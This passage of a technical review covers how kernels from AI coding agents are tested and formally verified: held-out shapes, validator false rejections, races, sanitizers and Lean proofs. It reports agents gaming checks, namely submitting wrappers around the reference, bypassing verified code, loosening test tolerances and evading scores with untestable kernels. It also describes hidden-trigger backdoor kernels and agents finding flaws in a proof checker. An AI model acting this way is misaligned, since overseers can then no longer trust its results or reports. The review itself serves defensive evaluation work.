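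A model can still adapt to the limits of the generator. If the generator never draws a size above 4,096, the reward doesn't penalize a kernel that fails on larger sizes. To measure how well kernels generalize, a tester needs a separate set of shapes that never affects the reward.

### Testing finished kernels at unseen shapes

In AgentKernelArena, Younesian and colleagues tested coding agents' finished kernels at shapes the agents had not seen, including sizes that are not powers of two and tensors with more dimensions. In each of the 196 tasks, an agent such as Claude Code or Codex tries to write a fast kernel for AMD GPUs. In 172 tasks, the agent improves an existing kernel written in Triton or in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. In the other 24, it writes a HIP kernel from PyTorch code.

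Most improvements to existing kernels carried over to the new shapes. Kernels written from PyTorch code were correct substantially less often at the new shapes than at the visible ones, where six of the eight combinations of agent and model had produced correct kernels in at least 97% of attempts. Younesian and colleagues attribute the drop to hard-coded assumptions about shape. Testing several visible shapes was therefore not enough to prevent shape-specific code. The existing kernels may have done better because they already contained code for general sizes.

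The benchmark summarizes the loss as a generalization gap:

gap = (mean speedup at seen shapes − mean speedup at unseen shapes) / mean speedup at seen shapes

If speedup drops from 4× to 3×, the gap is 25%. AgentKernelArena's main averages count incorrect kernels as 0×. If the gap is calculated from averages like these, it reflects both lost speed and lost correctness.

AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) describes a program that reports correctness and speedup separately. A coding agent writes the new shapes, and the program runs the original and optimized kernels on them. Correctness is the share of the original's passing cases that the optimized kernel also passes. If the original passes 40 cases and the optimized kernel passes 30 of them, correctness is 75%. The measure leaves out cases the original fails because the agent may propose shapes that the operation doesn't support.

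Claude Code, Codex or Cursor can write the shapes, and these are also the agents in the benchmark. An agent might overlook the same sizes in its tests as in its kernels, so a fixed list of boundary sizes is a useful addition.

AMD's *What is AgentKernelArena?* lists producing rewards for reinforcement learning as one use of the software. An ordinary run doesn't include the test on held-out shapes, which a user starts by hand afterwards. A developer who adds those shapes to the reward needs another unseen set for the final evaluation.

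Sakana AI's benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each task with several input configurations and several sets of starting weights. Its developers first ran their own system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. The drop came from removing flawed tasks, not from testing new shapes, so their timings at new shapes are more relevant here. Only some kernels kept their advantage in those timings.

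### What training papers say about coverage

Descriptions of training rewards often leave out how many shapes and dtypes the tests cover. Zhou and colleagues use inputs that cover "the required shapes and data types" but give no number. Liu and colleagues describe a fixed protocol, such as testing on several random inputs. *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) has a 200-operator benchmark designed to test changing shapes, but uses it to evaluate kernels, not to train a model.

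None of these papers compares a model trained with a narrow check to one trained with a broad check, so they can't show how much broader checking during training improves the kernels. The closest result comes from Zhou and colleagues, who gave an untrained model their tools and raised the number of single-operation KernelBench problems it solved correctly from 49 to 71 out of 100. The tools included documentation and performance measurements as well as tests, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

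A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a test suite of five random inputs at a fixed shape and the other with a suite that varies shapes, dtypes and values. It would then score both copies on a third suite that neither had encountered.

### Correct kernels that validators refuse

Broader suites can also reject more correct kernels. If each of 32 tests has an independent 0.5% chance of failing a correct kernel, about 15% of correct kernels will fail at least one. In training, each false rejection discourages code that works.

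KernelAudit measured how often this happens with six published validators, the programs that accept or reject kernels. Li and colleagues labelled 716 kernels with a separate audit, which found no violation in 172, found violations in 397 and reached no verdict on 147. Each validator makes five comparisons per kernel, and each refused some of the 172:

| Validator | fp32 tolerance | Other rules | Refused, of 172 |
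|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | None | 9 (5.2%) |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | Timing | 11 (6.4%) |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | Library calls | 14 (8.1%) |
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | Library calls | 15 (8.7%) |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | None | 17 (9.9%) |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | None | 21 (12.2%) |

The tested versions of KernelGYM, KernelBench and robust-kbench reject a kernel only if it fails a numerical test or fails to run. Their rejections increase as the tolerance tightens, so ordinary rounding probably explains many of the additional ones. For the other three validators, the totals don't separate numerical failures from violations of library or timing rules.

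The labels are uncertain too. Based on a blind human review of 120 kernels, about 7% of those labeled clean actually broke a rule, so some of the refusals may have been justified. The differences between validators are more reliable than the exact rates because all six judged the same kernels.

Li and colleagues also used the validators to choose one of five candidate kernels for each of 232 tasks. The six validators found an acceptable kernel for 40% to 91% of tasks, but human reviewers judged 15% to 41% of the chosen kernels to be wrong or against the rules. The stricter audit chose a kernel for only 27% of tasks, and one or two of its 62 choices were bad. Its coverage was low mainly because evidence was missing. Of the 1,160 candidates, 789 received no verdict and only 187 failed.

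A training program should record "no verdict" separately from "wrong". If the reference crashes or the machine runs out of memory because of another job, the program can leave the attempt out of the update. If the kernel itself causes the crash or timeout, the attempt should receive no reward. Otherwise, the model could learn to avoid a failing score by making its kernels impossible to test.

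## Faults that sampled tests miss, and other ways to find them

Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of the inputs that a test generator produces. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Fault | Share of inputs affected | Chance that 30 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mask on the last tile, blocks of 128 | 99.2% | Practically zero | 1 |
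| Wrong at one length in ten | 10% | 4% | 29 |
| Wrong on one input in 1,000 | 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |
| Wrong if the first element has one particular value | 1 in 16.8 million | 99.9998% | 50 million |

The missing mask matters at every length that isn't a multiple of 128, so almost any random length triggers the fault, though a test detects it only if the values and tolerance make the error visible. Broad sampling works well for structural faults like this one but is unlikely to catch faults that depend on rare conditions.

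The fault in the last row could be deliberate. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, point out that it is trivial to write a softmax kernel that works normally but runs other code when the input contains hidden trigger values. On a CPU, `torch.rand` draws from about 16.8 million equally likely fp32 values, so a trigger that checks two elements would fire by chance about once in 280 trillion tests.

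Testers can choose inputs that trigger conditions random sampling would rarely produce. A random length between 1 and 4,096 is 1 about once in 4,096 draws on average, while a list of boundary sizes always includes it. Choosing inputs helps only with conditions the tester has thought of, and some faults don't depend on the input at all.

### Races that depend on timing

A race occurs when two threads use the same memory, at least one of them writes, and nothing fixes the order. The result then depends on which thread gets there first. Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026), in *SentryWard*, found one in FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels. Pairs of threads exchange their largest scores through a shared buffer and then reuse the buffer for their sums:

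```
buffer[me] = my_max
barrier
row_max = max(my_max, buffer[partner])
                                  # a barrier is missing here
buffer[me] = my_sum
```

Because the kernel is missing a barrier, a thread can overwrite the maximum with a sum before its slower partner reads it. The kernel still passed all 1,534 test cases on an NVIDIA B200 GPU. When Wu and colleagues added a delay before the read, 637 cases gave wrong outputs. With the barrier restored, all 1,534 passed under the same delay.

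*A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports a race in FlashAttention-4 that never showed up in 17,760 test runs. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 5,900. At that rate, a kernel called ten million times in a training run would fail about 1,700 times. The rate could also be higher on another GPU or under a heavier load.

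Tests of a compiled kernel can't detect a fault in the source code that the compiler has corrected. One kernel in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix kernels, is written to free a region of on-chip memory without waiting for reads from it to finish. The compiler in CUDA 13.2 inserts the missing wait, so the compiled kernel is correct. Another version of the compiler may not insert it, because the source code doesn't require it.

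### Stray writes, earlier calls and code that never runs

A test can miss a write outside the output because PyTorch rounds each memory request up to a multiple of 512 bytes. A vector of 1,000 fp32 numbers needs 4,000 bytes but gets 4,096. If a kernel with blocks of 256 threads lacks its bounds check, the 24 extra threads write 96 bytes past the end of the vector, which exactly fills the spare space. The same kernel could corrupt a neighbouring array in a program that packs its memory more tightly.

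Other faults appear only after a particular sequence of calls. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) describes a small kernel in which two blocks each take a ticket from a shared counter. The block with ticket 0 does the first job and the block with ticket 1 does the second, so the counter has to start at 0. If a program launched the kernel again without resetting the counter, the blocks would take tickets 2 and 3 and do nothing. The output would still hold the results of the first call, so a test that repeated the same input would pass. A suite should therefore call each kernel several times, changing the inputs and shapes between calls.

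A test can also pass without running the custom code. Li and colleagues found that kernel C5-01485, for example, calls only PyTorch. Its unused CUDA function, written for the image-recognition network MobileNetV1, should return a tensor of shape [10, 32, 112, 112] but returns [32, 224, 224]. The code that allocates the output leaves out the batch of ten images and doesn't halve the height and width. In nine of the 2,514 combinations of kernel and dtype in the follow-up study, the file's own settings turned off the custom computation.

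### What sanitizers and repeated runs add

A sanitizer checks a program for forbidden operations while it runs and reports them even if the output is right. Li and colleagues ran NVIDIA's GPU sanitizer, Compute Sanitizer, on their 838 published kernels and got a usable result for 778. It flagged 50 of them: 41 from KernelBench's samples, nine from Sakana AI's archive and none from CUDA-L1. It used about 89 GPU hours per 1,000 kernels, roughly the same as 32 random draws.

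The sanitizer was the only source of a finding for just two of the 548 kernels that had passed the basic check. This probably understates its value, because most of the other kernels already had a finding for rejecting fp16 or bf16 inputs, and any of those that also had a race would not count among the two.

The sanitizer's bounds check can miss stray writes in PyTorch programs. PyTorch requests large blocks of memory from CUDA and divides them among tensors, so a write that runs past one tensor into the next stays within a valid block. Setting the environment variable `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING=1` gives each tensor its own allocation, so the sanitizer can detect writes outside it.

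Racecheck, Compute Sanitizer's race detector, checks only shared memory, the on-chip memory that threads in a block have in common. It flagged a softmax kernel with a missing barrier that Martínez and Sorensen had seen pass KernelBench's check. It also reported races in NVIDIA's own matrix-multiplication kernels. Martínez and Sorensen took those reports as a sign of false positives but didn't establish whether they were wrong, and Wu and colleagues have since found real synchronization faults in NVIDIA's CUTLASS library.

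Repeated runs are simpler and don't need a special tool. As Shah and Shrestha note, a kernel that has passed an ordinary check can still give different outputs from run to run. But repetition works only if the timing varies enough to change the result, and in FlashMLA it didn't. Adding delays before reads and after writes tests for races more directly, although the tester has to guess where to put them.

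### Proving a small kernel correct

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof about every input the contract allows. Koska and colleagues, at SF Tensor, proved a kernel that multiplies each element of a vector by one number and adds another. In outline:

```
i = block_number * block_size + thread_number
if i >= N: exit
y[i] = a * x[i] + b
```

They worked with the kernel's PTX code, the low-level instructions that NVIDIA's tools translate into machine code. The argument goes as follows:

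1. **State the specification.** For every length N and every i from 0 to N − 1, y[i] must equal a·x[i] + b at the end. The launch must supply at least N threads, and x and y must not overlap.
2. **Define the machine.** A mathematical model gives the effect of each instruction and the values a thread may read when other threads are writing.
3. **Follow one thread with an unknown number i.** If i ≥ N, it exits. Otherwise, it writes a·x[i] + b to y[i].
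4. **Combine the threads.** No two threads have the same i, so no element has two writers. There are at least N threads, so every element has one.
5. **Check the proof.** Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, verifies each step.

N remains a symbol, so one proof covers lengths of 1, 257 and 1,000. Without the guard, step 3 would fail because a thread with i ≥ N would write outside y. Step 4 would fail if the launch rounded the number of blocks down, because no thread would write the last elements.

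Koska and colleagues also prove that at least one complete run exists. Without this proof, a mistake in the model could rule out every run, and the statement that all completed runs give the right answer would be true whatever the kernel computed. They don't prove that a kernel always finishes. They also assume that NVIDIA's compiler and hardware follow the rules for PTX, and that the kernel never does anything those rules leave undefined.

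The proof treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. In exact arithmetic, a running total never gets stuck at 2,048, as it can in fp16, and a softmax that doesn't subtract the row's maximum never overflows. A kernel with either fault could therefore have a valid proof and still return wrong answers on a GPU.

Some tools prove only that a kernel is safe, meaning it stays within its memory and has no races. Pasham (2026), in *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust*, notes that safe code can still subtract where it should add. *ProofWright*, which uses language models to help verify CUDA kernels, established safety for 74% of its kernels for KernelBench's single-operation tasks. According to Martínez and Sorensen, it showed that 14% compute the right function.

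### The case against testing from Kuiper's developers

In June 2026, Martínez and Sorensen of Microsoft Research argued that testing is "hopelessly inadequate" for AI-generated kernels because it accepts wrong kernels and rejects correct ones. They helped develop Kuiper, a language in which a kernel's code includes its specification and proof. A verifier checks the proof, and Kuiper then translates the code into CUDA.

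Their wrong kernels are three versions of softmax that pass KernelBench's check even at the current fp32 tolerance of 0.0001. One lacks a barrier, one skips half of the output, and one stores every value one position too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, the last two had errors of 0.00077 and 0.00065, large enough to fail at the same tolerance. These examples are evidence against one benchmark's shape and tolerance more than against testing in general. The hidden trigger is a better argument against testing, since no practical number of samples would find it.

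The correct kernels that failed are less clear-cut. One, a textbook matrix multiplication that added 1,048,576 products for each output, differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5. With inputs between 0 and 1, the outputs are near 262,000, so the error is about 0.02%, or twice the allowance. (Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as being of order one, but rounding could hardly cause an error of 53.5 in outputs that small.) When they switched to Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects rounding error, the difference fell to about 0.03. PyTorch's result was therefore probably close to exact, and a contract that requires an accuracy of 0.01% would justify rejecting the textbook kernel.

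Five Triton matrix multiplications failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed at 0.001. Triton uses TF32 for these multiplications by default, and all five passed at the stricter tolerance once they used full fp32. Whether the original versions were correct depends on the precision the contract requires.

A Kuiper proof wouldn't settle either dispute. For operations that add many numbers, Kuiper proves only that the result approximates the exact answer, without bounding the error. The textbook sum and the Kahan sum satisfy the same specification, so the proof could not detect the loss of accuracy that an ordinary test found.

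AI agents used Kuiper to write verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, and all of them pass the benchmark's check. The specification fixes the exact floating-point output for 14 kernels according to the paper's text, or 22 according to its appendix, and the rest have approximate specifications. Small pieces of unverified CPU code connect the kernels to the benchmark, and the verifier still accepts a few technical facts without proof. The kernels are not yet competitive in speed with hand-tuned CUDA, so the result doesn't show that agents can verify the heavily optimized code that a speedup reward encourages.

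### Proofs of production kernels

TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, works on existing code. A developer writes a specification in Lean, and the tool tries to prove that the compiled kernel has no races, finishes, produces output within tolerance, and leaves other memory untouched. According to Sutter, it proved 83 of 149 kernel instances. The 149 included every kernel in FlashAttention-2, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, as well as those in DeepGEMM, a library for matrix multiplication.

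Of the 102 FlashAttention instances, 56 passed all four proofs, and each of the other 46 failed because of a bug in the source code. The TensorLean team reported 38 distinct bugs in six projects, 23 of them in FlashAttention. Half of the bugs involved memory access errors, 13 were numerical and seven were races, with some in more than one category.

SentryWard, the tool that Wu and colleagues used on FlashMLA, is more automatic but covers less. It first proves that the barriers impose the same order on memory accesses however the threads are timed. It can then treat the kernel as an ordinary formula and compare it with a PyTorch reference. Of 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, it verified 105 and flagged 64 for possible faults in synchronization or memory use. It could not handle another 17 because their control flow depends on data. A flagged kernel can still produce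 correct output, as the CUTLASS kernel with the compiler-inserted wait does.

Each SentryWard proof covers all input values and all timings, but only one fixed set of shapes. If the contract allows many shapes, the tester still has to sample them. At the median time of 14.9 seconds per successful proof, 20 boundary shapes would take about five minutes.

| Tool | Kernels | Proved | Treatment of floating-point numbers |
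|---|---|---|---|
| Kuiper | 100 that AI agents wrote for KernelBench tasks | 100 | Exact for simple operations, otherwise no limit on the error |
| TensorLean | 149 instances from existing projects | 83 | Rounding error within a stated tolerance |
| SentryWard | 189 configurations from existing projects | 105 | Exact real numbers |
| Koska and colleagues' model | 9 small handwritten kernels | 9 | Exact real numbers |

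The success rates aren't comparable, because the first and last rows contain kernels written to be proved.

Proofs can also help make kernels faster. Wu and colleagues removed barriers and other waits one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the kernel still passed the synchronization and memory checks. This worked for 83 of 95 kernels and reduced running time by up to 15%, with a median of 1%. If the reward were based on sampled tests, a model could speed up a kernel by deleting a necessary barrier, as long as the tests never triggered the timing that causes a failure.

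### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that a kernel meets its specification, which may itself be incomplete. If the specification for softmax required only that each row sum to 1, a kernel that returned 1/n for every element of a row of length n would satisfy it. A proof also can't determine which shapes a kernel has to support.

Specifications are much shorter than kernels, which makes them easier to review. TensorLean's run to 10,278 lines for 151,285 lines of kernel source, which is still a lot for people to read closely. AI agents may also take shortcuts if their only goal is to get a solution accepted. Martínez and Sorensen's agents at first submitted wrappers around the PyTorch reference, CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel, and test programs with loosened tolerances. The researchers banned these tricks, searched the code for commands that skip a proof, and had a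 person review every solution.

The proof checker can have bugs too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in Lean's checker, and links to reports on two episodes in August 2026. (The "kernels" in the title are proof checkers, not GPU programs.) Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and one command runs a proof through all of them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. Koska and colleagues confirmed that their proofs contain no gaps and use only Lean's three standard axioms.

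### What AI-written proofs have changed about the cost

Proofs have traditionally been too laborious for everyday kernels, and they are still long. Koska and colleagues needed 34,034 lines of proof for 454 instructions, about 75 lines per instruction. Half of those lines are for one matrix multiplication that loads the next tile while computing the current one. Koska and colleagues wrote the PTX by hand to keep it simple, and they expect optimized compiler output to be harder.

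Language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, helped write these proofs. The researchers reviewed the kernels, the specifications and the model of the GPU, while Lean checked the proofs. So a person doesn't have to read all 34,034 lines, and a language model's mistake normally leads to a rejected proof instead of a wrong result.

Sharing parts of proofs also reduces the work. In Kuiper, a new task takes about 60 to 150 lines once verified building blocks exist for its group. After an agent finished mean squared error, three other loss functions needed only about 60 lines each. Most of the effort went into the building blocks, and people helped design the larger ones.

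None of these studies compares the hours or money it spent with what human-written proofs require, so the size of the saving is unknown. The best figure for a single kernel is ProofWright's overhead of about three minutes, or 50 hours for 1,000 kernels. That is more than the 25 GPU hours for five random draws but less than the 114 for the boundary-value tests in Li and colleagues' study. A training program could spend that much time on safety proofs. Proving that a kernel computes the right function takes more work, so the agents using Kuiper start on that proof only after the kernel passes KernelBench's tests.
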